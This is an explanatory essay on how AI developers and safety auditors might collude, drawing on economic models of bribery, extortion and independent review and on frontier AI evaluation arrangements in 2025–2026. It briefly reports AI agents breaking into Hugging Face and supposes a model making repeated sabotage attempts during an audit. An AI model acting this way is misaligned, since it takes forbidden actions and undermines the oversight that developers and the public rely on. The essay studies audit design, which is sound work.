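# Information Asymmetry and Collusion in AI Safety Audits

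## Developers, auditors and what counts as collusion

In an AI safety audit, an *auditor* examines an AI system, or the company that builds it (the *developer*), and reports whether the system or the company's practices are acceptable. The auditor may be a commercial firm, a nonprofit institute or a public body. The report's *audience* is everyone who relies on it, including regulators, customers and the general public. Economists call the audience the principal because the auditor is supposed to work for its benefit. In a *clean report* the auditor finds the system or practices acceptable, and in an *adverse report* it does not.

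Outsiders need an auditor because the developer knows far more about its own system than they can find out. But the same ignorance makes them easy to mislead. Collusion is an understanding between developer and auditor, spoken or not, that the report will be more favorable than the auditor's real opinion. Readers of the report may have no way to notice it. The likelihood of collusion depends on what each side stands to gain, who knows what, and whether anyone else can form a separate opinion and compare it with the report.

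### What an audit produces, and for whom

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. It defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment may involve either or both. A frontier AI audit involves both, against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information, and people from outside the company must carry it out. "Frontier" systems are general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would write a report with a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives would get the full text, as would regulators in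 some cases, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. An auditor can therefore be frank in the full report and vague in the version for everyone else.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) uses an older, looser definition, in which a third-party auditor is someone who sees restricted information and then either vouches for the developer's claims or releases the information in aggregated or anonymised form. This definition is more useful for thinking about collusion, because a nonprofit that calls its work an "assessment" can slant its findings just as easily as a licensed firm can.

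Both groups of writers, like most policy writers, call the auditor the "third party" because the developer makes claims to the public and the auditor checks them from outside. But if the developer and auditor might act together, the third party is someone independent of both, whose own judgement can be compared with the auditor's report. *Independent reviewer* is a clearer name for that role. A second auditor could fill it, as could a regulator's technical staff or the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create on the model of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

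Who counts as the auditor and who counts as the independent reviewer depends on which two parties might be colluding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report that the developer Anthropic wrote about its own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review of the same report among its evidence. If the concern is that Anthropic's internal reviewers went easy on their colleagues, METR is the independent reviewer. If the concern is that METR went easy on Anthropic, METR is the auditor, and someone else has to be the independent reviewer.

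Internal audit is a permanent arrangement in which the two parties that might collude, the managers and the internal audit team, sit within one company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as a function that examines a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Internal audit goes back to the 1930s and is now routine in listed companies and banks. The board is the first audience for the team's findings, and a favour to the team can be a budget or a promotion. Gomez and colleagues set out three ways to staff the function: an in-house team, a Chief Audit Executive who brings in outside specialists, or a fully outsourced provider. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets to outsiders but raises more doubts about independence.

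The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't specify who does the checking. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance. The assurance they found was mostly outside testing of particular models, along with security certificates.

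### Who knows what

*Information asymmetry* means that one party knows something relevant that another does not. An audit involves three such gaps, and collusion affects each differently.

The most familiar information asymmetry is between the developer and the auditor, and concerns the system being audited. The developer trained the model, keeps the logs and knows which tests it ran and which it abandoned. An auditor sees only what it has time and permission to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says deeper access should close this gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

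The auditor also knows more about the findings than its audience does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of an exercise in which developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant, the participants approved which non-public information could be released, and METR then wrote the public report. This procedure is not necessarily improper, since some details would help criminals or competitors. But readers of the public report have to trust that it is consistent with the private ones.

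The developer and the auditor also know only part of each other's position. The developer may not know how much the auditor wants to be hired again, or whether the auditor would be offended by a hint at collusion and publish it. The auditor may not know how much an adverse report would harm the developer, and so what its own silence is worth. They can therefore fail to arrange a false report even when both would gain from it, much as a buyer and a seller can miss a mutually beneficial deal because each misjudges what the other will accept.

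Closing the information gap between the developer and the auditor can widen the gap between the auditor and its audience. An auditor working in the developer's office learns more about the system, but the audience won't know what it has learned unless the auditor is free to publish.

### Collusion, capture and four cases

Collusion occurs when an auditor reports something other than what they believe because of an explicit or tacit understanding with the developer. Anything the developer gives in return, such as money, future contracts or continued access, is a *side payment*. The definition does not depend on whether the report is true. An auditor who believes a system is dangerous but takes money to call it safe has colluded, even if the system turns out to be safe.

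In the plainest case of collusion, an auditor finds that a model will help with something dangerous, and the developer pays the auditor to leave that out of its report. Both agree to this because they gain from it, so the remedy is to make the deal unprofitable by raising what the auditor loses if someone exposes the omission or what it earns by reporting the finding.

If the developer shows the auditor a different version of the model from the one it will release, and the auditor reports accurately on what it saw, this is not collusion. The report may mislead everyone, but it matches what the auditor believes. If the developer did this on purpose, the auditor is one of the people it deceived. Something similar happened without deceit before the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested several early versions but could not fine-tune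 them (train them further on chosen tasks) and never had the final version. The final version had a longer context length and solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card, in a passage that *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces, so readers could discount the results accordingly.

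Testing only the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It would help to give auditors access to the right versions at the right time and some way to check that the model under test is the one in use, and to have them state frankly what they could not examine. Threatening them with larger fines would not help with either problem.

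An auditor that softens its wording to keep its access is harder to classify. Its notes might record repeated attempts at sabotage while its report mentions only "some behaviour of interest", because it hopes to be invited back next year. This can be collusion even if no money changes hands and nobody discusses it, because access is valuable and a tacit understanding is enough. If the developer has signalled that it invites back only gentle auditors, for example by dropping earlier critics, and the auditor softens its report in response, the two have colluded. If the developer gave no such signal and would have accepted a blunt report, the auditor has censored itself without colluding, though its report is still untruthful.

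Auditors have probably softened or withheld negative findings at least occasionally to stay on good terms with developers. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. This is evidence that evaluators have a motive and an opportunity to do so, but not that any have. Penalties for false statements would do little to prevent it, because auditors can nearly always defend mild wording as a matter of judgement. It would do more good to take away the developer's power to end access, or to give auditors a right to publish without the developer's approval.

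Last, developer and auditor may look at the same evidence, sincerely agree that the system is safe, and be wrong. This is not collusion, however bad the consequences. Honest mistakes are easy to make when auditors have little time and a lot of evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. More time, better tests and auditors with different training would reduce such errors. Punishing honest mistakes could make matters worse, because an auditor who expects to suffer for every one has reason to hedge everything or to report adversely whenever in doubt.

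*Capture* is the slow process by which an auditor comes to share the developer's outlook, or to put the developer's interests first, through dependence, habit or friendship. It requires no agreement between them. A captured auditor may hold back what it believes, or it may have come to believe what the developer believes, in which case its clean reports are sincere. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes roughly this charge, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. The ties are real, and METR deserves some credit for volunteering them, but they do not show that any particular METR judgement was biased. The usual remedies for capture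 are disclosure, cooling-off periods between jobs, and periodic changes of auditor.

Any of these can produce a clean report on an unsafe system. If an independent reviewer examines the system and disagrees, the report is probably wrong, but the reviewer still doesn't know why. Any automatic penalty for disagreement will therefore fall on honest auditors as well as corrupt ones.

### Outside evaluation in late 2026

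METR's early work shows how recently AI safety auditing began. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR insisted that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude. Its work with the companies consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

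By December 2025, practice had progressed only a little. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user, that their assessments were one-off, and that confidential, custom contracts usually governed them. They wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, though they also count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

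In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went further and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun doing this with a team from METR, and in November OpenAI signed more limited agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

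Secrecy has weakened the most among METR's old reasons for refusing the word "audit". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes terms under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish. Access has clearly widened too, but Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. The companies also still choose who examines them, and the arrangements remain voluntary.

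None of these accounts includes a proven case of collusion in a frontier AI audit. Brundage and colleagues, summarising practice up to the end of 2025, describe potential conflicts of interest. Mother Jones complains that OpenAI controls whom the assessors may speak to and, in many cases, who the assessors are. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. None of these complaints about pressure and control shows that an auditor reported something it did not believe. But the lack of proven cases is weak evidence that no collusion has happened, because the field is young, most of its contracts are confidential, and a tacit understanding leaves no written record. Proof would probably require a record of a payment, testimony from someone involved, or an early draft with the messages explaining why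 it changed. For now, the reasons to worry come from economic theory and from older kinds of audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

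## When bribing an auditor pays

Since the 1980s, economists have studied deals between auditors and the people they audit, mostly with a three-party model. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, described a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one of his examples, managers supervise workers for shareholders. In another, a PhD adviser supervises a student for the economics profession. In an AI audit, the principal is the audience, the agent is the developer and the supervisor is the auditor.

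### Payments the audience cannot see

Tirole's main example is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrive, so a production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The principal can then base the worker's pay on the report.

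If the worker can secretly pay the engineer to report a low count, a fixed salary gives the engineer no reason to refuse. Tirole works through an extreme case in which the principal pays only the engineer, who then pays the worker under a private contract. The two do best by reporting whichever count earns the most and splitting the proceeds. The principal cannot get the true count at any price and might as well not hire an engineer. Tirole did not think this was the normal case. If the principal can later observe something else that depends on the quality of the parts, tying the engineer's pay to it makes the engineer useful again.

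Tirole cited the work of the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that supervisors cover for their subordinates. Crozier had studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. He found that managers struggled to learn anything about the shops from the foremen, who mostly sided with their workers.

### What it costs to keep the auditor honest

Suppose an auditor has found a problem with a developer's system and can prove it. An adverse report would cost the developer L, including any fine, the delayed release and lost customers. A false clean report saves the developer L, which it can share with the auditor. If the auditor reports the problem, it gets a reward w on top of its ordinary fee. For now, suppose nobody else will ever check.

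The developer will make a side payment t as long as t is no more than L, since beyond that it would rather take the adverse report. The auditor may not get the full benefit of t. If a share k of each payment reaches it as value, it gets kt for lying and w for telling the truth. It will therefore refuse any payment below w/k. The two can strike a deal only if some payment is both large enough for the auditor and small enough for the developer, which means that w/k must be less than L. To rule out a deal, the audience needs

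w ≥ kL.

Take L = 100 and k = 1, so that the auditor gets full value from every payment. If the reward is 60, any side payment between 60 and 100 leaves both parties better off than a truthful report would. If the reward is 100, no side payment can benefit both. If k = 0.5, a payment of 100 is worth only 50 to the auditor, so a reward of 50 is enough to prevent a bribe. With no reward, an auditor who cares only about money will sell a clean report for almost nothing.

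How the developer and the auditor would divide the saving doesn't affect whether a bribe pays. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) gives the developer all the bargaining power, so the developer would offer barely more than the minimum the auditor would accept. An auditor with more bargaining power would get more of the 100 saved, but the reward needed to prevent any deal would be the same.

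Kofman and Lawarrée call the k = 1 arrangement a "bounty-hunter" scheme and point out that it does the principal little good. In their model, the principal recovers exactly what the agent loses but has to pass all of it to the auditor, so the principal gets honest reports but no money from them. An audience that cares about safety would still value those reports, though they would be expensive.

The audience does better if side payments are wasteful. The share k comes from the model in Suzuki (2011), *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, which explains that k falls below 1 because the principal tries to prevent such payments, making them hard to organise and using up resources. For example, a developer that cannot hand over 100 in cash might offer a consulting contract for 100 instead. If the auditor has to do 80 worth of work to earn it, k is 0.2 and a reward of 20 is enough.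 Rules against gifts and side contracts therefore help even when people get round them, because the workarounds lower k.

The developer can also pay the auditor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) studies deals in which an agent pays a supervisor, before any finding exists, to stop monitoring. Suppose an audit has a one in five chance of finding a problem, and looking takes effort worth 2 to the auditor. With L = 100, the developer will pay up to 20 to avoid the audit, which at k = 0.5 is worth 10 to the auditor. By accepting, the auditor gives up a one in five chance of w but saves 2 in effort, so w has to be at least 60 to prevent the deal, whereas 50 is enough to stop the auditor from hiding a finding. The gap shrinks if looking takes little effort or usually finds a problem, and Bac and Kucuksenel find that under roughly these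 conditions the principal can ignore this type of collusion. Such deals are hard on readers of an audit report, because an auditor who has agreed not to test for something can still write a report with no false statements.

### Rewards and false alarms

An auditor who earns 50 for every adverse report has a reason to write one about a safe system. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*, compare two police officers. The first stops drunk drivers and needs a blood test to convict them. A bonus for each conviction makes this officer less willing to take a bribe, and it does not harm sober drivers, because the officer cannot fake the test. The second catches drivers who run red lights, and because a court will take the officer's word, the same bonus gives the officer a reason to accuse drivers who stopped.

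An auditor can also demand money from a developer that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the auditor finds no problem but could claim otherwise and collect a bonus of 50. The false claim would cost the developer 100, so the developer will pay to prevent it, and the auditor will accept any payment worth more than 50 to it. Khalil and colleagues call this extortion. In *Monitoring and Collusion*, Acemoglu (1994) finds that it happens routinely in a model where the auditor can hide problems or invent them. The resulting reports are accurate, and the auditor reports every problem it finds, as the shareholders intended. But when it finds none, even a careful manager has to match the bonus to get a clean report.

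Demanding proof before paying the reward removes most of this temptation, but perhaps not all of it if the developer can help manufacture favourable evidence. In the model of Khalil and colleagues, an auditor may find proof of good work, proof of bad work or nothing conclusive. It cannot forge proof alone, but it can forge proof of good work with the agent's help. To prevent this, the principal has to reward the auditor for reporting that it found nothing conclusive. But then an auditor with real proof of good work can earn more by hiding it, and can extort money from the agent by threatening to do so. Khalil and colleagues conclude that the principal may sometimes have to tolerate bribery but should never tolerate extortion, because a bribe takes money from an agent who did bad work, while extortion takes it from one who did good work.

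A reward w that exceeds the developer's loss L can also encourage collusion. If L is 100 and w is 130, a developer with a safe system could agree to an adverse report, lose 100 and share the auditor's 130. Kofman and Lawarrée rule this out by assuming that the reward never exceeds the agent's loss. An audience that doesn't know L well could set w too low or too high.

### Heavier punishment and larger bribes

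Raising the penalty for an unsafe system gives the developer a stronger reason to build a safe one, but it can also give the developer enough reason to bribe the auditor if the system turns out unsafe. Suppose a regulator raises the penalty, L, from 100 to 400, while the auditor's reward is 50 and k is 0.5. Before the change, no side payment could tempt the auditor. Now the developer can offer up to 400, which is worth 200 to the auditor, so the reward must rise to 200 to keep the reports honest.

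*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor's report to set the terms for a manager who knows more than they do. Its central result is that the largest possible punishment for the manager is not the best one, even if the law sets no limit on punishment, audits are free and nobody minds risk. Without collusion, one would expect the heaviest punishment to work best under these conditions. But a heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. At some point the added deterrence is no longer worth that cost.

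Kofman and Lawarrée also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager's liability is high, so the risk of bribery is not an argument for small fines. If an adverse report costs the developer almost nothing, even an honest auditor contributes little. But their result does show that a regulator who increases fines without changing anything about the auditor may get fewer adverse reports because more developers are bribing their auditors.

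The calculation changes if the penalty is for the bribe rather than for the unsafe system. Suppose L is still 100, and a developer that bribes its auditor has a one in four chance of a separate fine of 200. A false clean report saves the developer 100 but exposes it to an expected fine of 50, so it will pay at most 50 for one. At k = 0.5, the reward that prevents a deal falls from 50 to 25. This reasoning suggests that lawmakers who want heavy penalties for developers would do better to impose more of them for deceiving the audience.

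### Living with some dishonest auditors

The condition w ≥ kL assumes that every auditor is willing to take a bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, suppose instead that only some auditors are dishonest and that the principal cannot tell which. The principal then has to pay the reward to honest auditors too, although they would have reported the problem anyway. If the principal pays no reward, the dishonest auditors take bribes, which weakens the effect of the punishment. Kofman and Lawarrée show that allowing this bribery can be better for the principal than paying the reward, and always is once the punishment is high enough.

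An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 audits find a problem and 90 of the auditors are honest. With L = 100 and k = 0.5, a reward of 50 costs 5,000 in total and produces ten more adverse reports, at 500 each. If L rises to 400, the reward rises to 200 and each of those ten reports costs 2,000. But the honest auditors' reports alone then give the developer an expected loss of 360, which is enough to make an unsafe system unprofitable, so the more expensive reward adds less deterrence.

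Two features of AI audits weaken the case for tolerance. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the principal loses money when an auditor lies and can compare that loss with the cost of the rewards. A false clean report on a dangerous AI system could do far more than 2,000 worth of harm on this scale, mostly to people who had no part in the decision. The argument also assumes that the developer usually gets an honest auditor. A developer that can choose its auditor, and has some idea of who would take a bribe, may get a dishonest one much more often than one time in ten.

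### When nobody has promised to audit

The analysis so far assumes that the audience always sends an auditor, but in practice it may decide not to. As Pollrich (2017) explains in *Mediated audits*, a principal announces audits so that the agent will behave, but once the agent's choices have revealed enough, a costly audit is no longer in the principal's interest. If the plan was to audit at random, outsiders can hardly tell whether the principal followed it. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil therefore looks for a contract that gives the principal a reason to audit as well as giving the agent a reason to comply.

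Khalil and Lawarrée (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that corruptible auditors make this much worse. If nobody is bound to carry out audits and the developer can compromise the auditor's independence fairly easily, the auditor can be useless. Even very heavy penalties for fraud may not make an audit worth having.

In a simplified version of the problem, one system in five has a fault, an audit costs 10, and the audience collects a fine of 100 whenever the auditor reports a fault. An audit by an incorruptible auditor brings in 20 on average, which more than covers its cost. If k is 1, however, the audience has to give the auditor the whole 100 to keep it honest, so it loses 10 on every audit. Raising the fine to 1,000 does not help, because the reward has to rise to 1,000 as well. An audience committed to auditing might accept the loss, since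 the prospect of an honest audit keeps developers careful. But an audience that is free to choose will skip the audit each time to save the 10, and developers will expect it to do so.

Khalil and Lawarrée conclude from this that independent external auditing is needed. They also argue that collusion is costly because someone may detect it later, and that audit reforms that penalise chief executives in cases of audit fraud are justified. This fits the distinction between punishing a fault and punishing its concealment, because a chief executive who fears being punished for concealment has less to gain from the auditor's silence.

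### What carries over to AI audits

In the economists' models, the principal hires the auditor, sets its pay and can bind it to a contract. Acemoglu acknowledges that in practice managers usually hire their own auditors, but he treats shareholders as the employer, reasoning that they could refuse to hire a manager who did not accept a collusion-proof auditor, or could shut the project down. The audience for an AI audit rarely has that much power. Some large customers could refuse to buy a system without a trustworthy audit, but the public cannot, and the evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026 were voluntary. Khalil and Lawarrée's warning therefore applies with some force, except that here the developer itself may decide against an audit next year.

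It is also unclear who would pay w. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the money comes from what the principal recovers from the agent. When a developer delays a release because of an adverse report, most of its loss is revenue that nobody else receives. Only a fine produces money that could go to the auditor, and L may be much larger than any fine. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $1 billion, and the auditor's annual budget is $20 million. Even if only a tenth of each side payment reached the auditor as value, the reward for a single adverse report would have to be $100 million, five years of the auditor's budget. An auditor that could earn that much from an adverse report would also be hard to trust when it issued one.

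The same calculation looks less hopeless if the developer cannot, or dares not, pay in cash. Tirole expected hidden transfers to be mostly non-monetary, and Acemoglu notes that a manager can reward an auditor by cooperating and making records easy to reach. For an AI evaluator, continued access may be the most valuable thing a developer can give. Access breaks the assumption that k is at most 1, because it can cost the developer very little yet be worth a great deal to an evaluator that cannot work without it. But the developer can offer only a limited amount of access. If all of it is worth $5 million to the evaluator, then $5 million is the most the evaluator can gain from a false clean report, however large L is. A reward or a conscience that outweighs $5 million will keep the evaluator honest. This protection disappears if the developer finds a way to pay money, or approaches one member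 of the evaluator's staff, for whom a tiny part of L would be a fortune.

A deal over access is hard to enforce, since neither side can take the other to court for breaking it, but the basic model assumes it can be enforced. Acemoglu drops this assumption and asks when an auditor would hide a finding without any deal, just to keep its position. He finds that this requires a long relationship, a believable threat to drop the auditor, and a position worth keeping. There must also be other plausible reasons for dismissing the auditor, or shareholders would take the dismissal as proof that something was wrong. Extra duties help, because the auditor could be dismissed for failing at them.

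AI evaluators meet several of these conditions. Their work with a developer can run for years, few organisations do it, and the developer can usually end it. Some dismissals would look more suspicious than others. If a developer lets a confidential testing contract lapse, outsiders may never know. But many people would ask questions if Anthropic ended METR's publicly announced place inside the company, so any threat to end it would be weaker.

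If this is how collusion would happen in AI audits, paying for adverse reports may be the wrong remedy. In Acemoglu's account, a bonus makes the auditor's position more valuable, which gives the auditor more reason to keep the manager happy, whereas the threat of legal punishment makes the position less valuable. He concludes that a flat fee combined with that threat controls the auditor better than a bonus does, and is closer to how auditors work in practice. How well the threat works depends on how likely someone is to discover a false report.

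## How an independent reviewer's judgement deters collusion

An independent reviewer can make discovery more likely by forming its own opinion of the system. The argument that this prevents collusion runs as follows:

1. The reviewer is more likely to contradict a false report than a true one.
2. The developer and the auditor can neither buy the reviewer's opinion nor steer it.
3. When the reviewer contradicts a false report, the developer or the auditor loses something.
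4. The two of them together therefore do better with a truthful report.

### Where the argument could fail

A reviewer can help deter collusion even if it is less reliable than the auditor. It will often know less about the system, and it may have less time and have to work from documents that the developer chose. If the two disagree, the auditor may well be right. Suppose the reviewer contradicts 30% of false clean reports and 10% of true adverse ones. An auditor who has found a problem then triples its risk of contradiction by hiding it, even though the reviewer misses most false clean reports. The reviewer has no deterrent effect if its disagreements are unrelated to whether the report is true.

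A developer that can bribe an auditor can also try to bribe the reviewer. Adding someone to watch the reviewer doesn't obviously help, because, as Kofman and Lawarrée point out, that person needs watching too, and so on. Still, even a reviewer who takes bribes can make collusion more expensive. *Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision* (Xiong, 2022) models a reviewer whom the auditor has to pay off out of its own bribe. Suppose again that an adverse report costs the developer 100 and that each payment loses half its value before it reaches the recipient. Without a reviewer, the auditor needs a reward of 50 to stay honest. If a reviewer detects 70% of false reports, the auditor needs only 15, because it can expect to keep a bribe only three times in ten. The reviewer needs a reward of 25, because a bribe that reaches it through the auditor has halved in value twice. The paper is unpublished,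 and the reviewer would need 50 if the developer could pay it directly.

Steering the reviewer is harder to prevent than bribing them. If the audience appoints the reviewer only after the auditor has reported, nobody knows in advance whom to pay. But the developer can still show the reviewer misleading evidence, and a colluding auditor can tell the developer what the reviewer will probably check.

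When a reviewer contradicts an auditor's clean report, the auditor may be hard to punish, because it can truthfully reply that experts often disagree and may be too small to pay a serious fine. But if the audience believes the reviewer, the developer suffers the delay and lost sales that it bribed the auditor to avoid, even if nobody punishes the auditor. This deters collusion only if the audience hears the reviewer's opinion and acts on it.

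Even if all this is true, the developer and auditor might still prefer to lie if the gain exceeds the expected cost of exposure. A developer with billions at stake may accept a high risk that the reviewer will contradict the report.

### When a truthful report pays

The condition below is simple arithmetic and does not come from a published model. Suppose the auditor has found a problem. As before, L is what an adverse report costs the developer and w is the auditor's reward for making one. The reviewer examines the case with probability p. If it does, it contradicts a false clean report with probability q and a true adverse report with probability r. The auditor pays a penalty F for either contradiction.

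Assume also that the developer loses L if the reviewer overturns a clean report, the same as it loses from an adverse report, and that a true adverse report stands even if the reviewer disputes it. Finally, assume that the auditor receives the full value of any side payment. Payments between the developer and the auditor then cancel out, so only their combined gains and losses matter.

If the auditor reports the problem, the developer loses L, while the auditor collects w and faces an expected penalty of prF. Together they get

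w − L − prF.

If the auditor hides the problem, it forgoes w. With probability pq the reviewer looks and contradicts the report, which costs the auditor F and the developer L. Together they get

−pqF − pqL.

The truthful report is at least as good for the two of them when

w + p(q − r)F + pqL ≥ L.

The right-hand side is what a successful lie saves. The left-hand side consists of the reward a lying auditor gives up, the extra penalty it can expect, and the developer's expected loss if the reviewer overturns the report.

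The table gives the smallest penalty that satisfies the condition when L = 100 and the auditor gets no reward.

| How often the reviewer looks (p) | Chance it contradicts a false clean report (q) | Chance it contradicts a true adverse report (r) | Smallest F that deters collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.7 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Half the time | 0.7 | 0.1 | 217 |
| One time in five | 0.7 | 0.1 | 717 |
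| Always | 0.3 | 0.1 | 350 |
| One time in five | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2,350 |
| Always | 0.4 | 0.4 | None |

If the reviewer checks one time in five instead of every time, the auditor's penalty has to rise from 50 to about 717, far more than five times as much. When the reviewer always checks, the developer expects to lose 70 by lying, so the auditor's expected penalty has to supply only the other 30. When the reviewer checks one time in five, the developer expects to lose only 14. The auditor's expected penalty then has to supply 86, and the auditor is much less likely to be penalised.

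In the last row q equals r, so the reviewer contradicts true adverse reports as often as false clean ones. The auditor then faces the same expected penalty whatever it reports, so raising F from 50 to 5,000 makes fewer people willing to be auditors but doesn't give them more reason to report truthfully. If r is larger than q, perhaps because the reviewer dislikes bad news, a heavier penalty gives the auditor more reason to lie.

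Even a good reviewer costs honest auditors money. With the penalty F at 717, r at 0.1 and one report in five reviewed, an honest auditor loses about 14 on average for each true adverse report. Someone has to pay it enough to accept that risk. A smaller penalty with more frequent reviews would be easier on honest auditors, but reviews cost money too.

The result also depends on how much the developer loses if a report is overturned. If a clean report is overturned a year after release, the developer has already had a year of sales. Suppose it then loses only 40. With a reviewer that always looks, the auditor's penalty F must be 120 rather than 50. If the developer is also fined for deceiving the audience, so that it loses 200 when overturned, its expected loss of 140 exceeds the 100 it would save, and the auditor needs no penalty. This is another reason to penalise developers for concealment,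 and a reason to finish the review before release.

The penalty must be somewhat higher to stop the developer from paying the auditor not to look. In the earlier example, an audit took effort worth 2 and had a one in five chance of finding a problem. An auditor who skips the work saves 2 every time, or 10 for each problem it would have found. With the always-present reviewer, F has to be about 67 instead of 50. This deterrent works even though the auditor has nothing to hide, because the reviewer only has to notice that a clean report was wrong.

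If the developer can offer nothing but access, the penalties needed to deter collusion are more realistic. If access is again worth at most $5 million to an evaluator, the evaluator will stay honest when lying adds $5 million to its expected penalty. With q at 0.7 and r at 0.1, F must be about $8 million if the reviewer always looks and about $42 million if it looks one time in five. An evaluator with an annual budget of $20 million could not pay the larger sum as a fine, but losing its reputation and all its future work might be as great a loss.

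### A cheap auditor and an incorruptible one

In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but will collude with the manager, or external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. Kofman and Lawarrée show that the best contract may use both, with the external auditor sent at random.

Suppose L is 100, and an external audit costs 30 and always finds the truth. If an internal auditor caught lying loses 400, externally auditing one in five clean reports is enough to keep it honest, because the pair's expected loss from lying is then 100, a fifth of the sum of 400 and 100. The external audits cost an average of 6 per clean report, whereas keeping the internal auditor honest with a reward alone would cost 100 for every problem it reported.

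As before, this works only if the shareholders have committed to the visits. Otherwise they will be tempted to save the 30 each time.

A developer's internal audit team matches the cheap auditor fairly well, but it is less clear who could be the incorruptible one. Outside evaluators such as METR still depend on the developer for access. A public body with its own staff and a legal right to inspect would come closer. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the external auditor is honest, so their model gives no basis for choosing between these candidates.

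### Two auditors who can both be bought

Three years later, Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether two corruptible auditors could police each other without an honest outsider. Both auditors examine the same agent (the developer, in an AI audit), learn the truth without error, and hold evidence that proves it. Neither can falsify its report without the agent's help. If their reports differ, the evidence shows who lied, and the principal rewards the truthful auditor and punishes the other. If the reports agree, the principal does neither.

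Suppose the developer would lose 100 from an adverse report. It has to bribe both auditors, so if it treats them equally it can offer each at most 50. Let the reward for exposing a liar and the penalty for lying both be 60. The auditors' payoffs are then as follows, with the first auditor's listed first.

| | Second auditor tells the truth | Second auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| **First auditor tells the truth** | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
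| **First auditor lies** | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

If the second auditor tells the truth, the first gets 0 by doing the same and loses 10 by lying. If the second lies, the first gets 60 by telling the truth and 50 by lying. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each auditor does better by telling the truth whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both lied. The reward and the penalty need only exceed half of what the developer stands to lose. Since both auditors report truthfully, the principal never has to pay the reward.

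The principal does have to pay for two audits. Kofman and Lawarrée show that it can't always avoid this by sending the second auditor only occasionally and raising the penalty to compensate. Suppose the principal sends a second auditor after half of all clean reports, offers a reward of 90 for exposing a liar, and never tells an auditor whether it is first or second. If each auditor expects the other to take a bribe, either will accept a bribe of 30, and the developer can afford about 67 for each. A larger penalty has no effect, because nobody is exposed and so nobody pays it. Everyone being honest is also stable if the penalty is large enough, but the developer and both auditors prefer the corrupt outcome.

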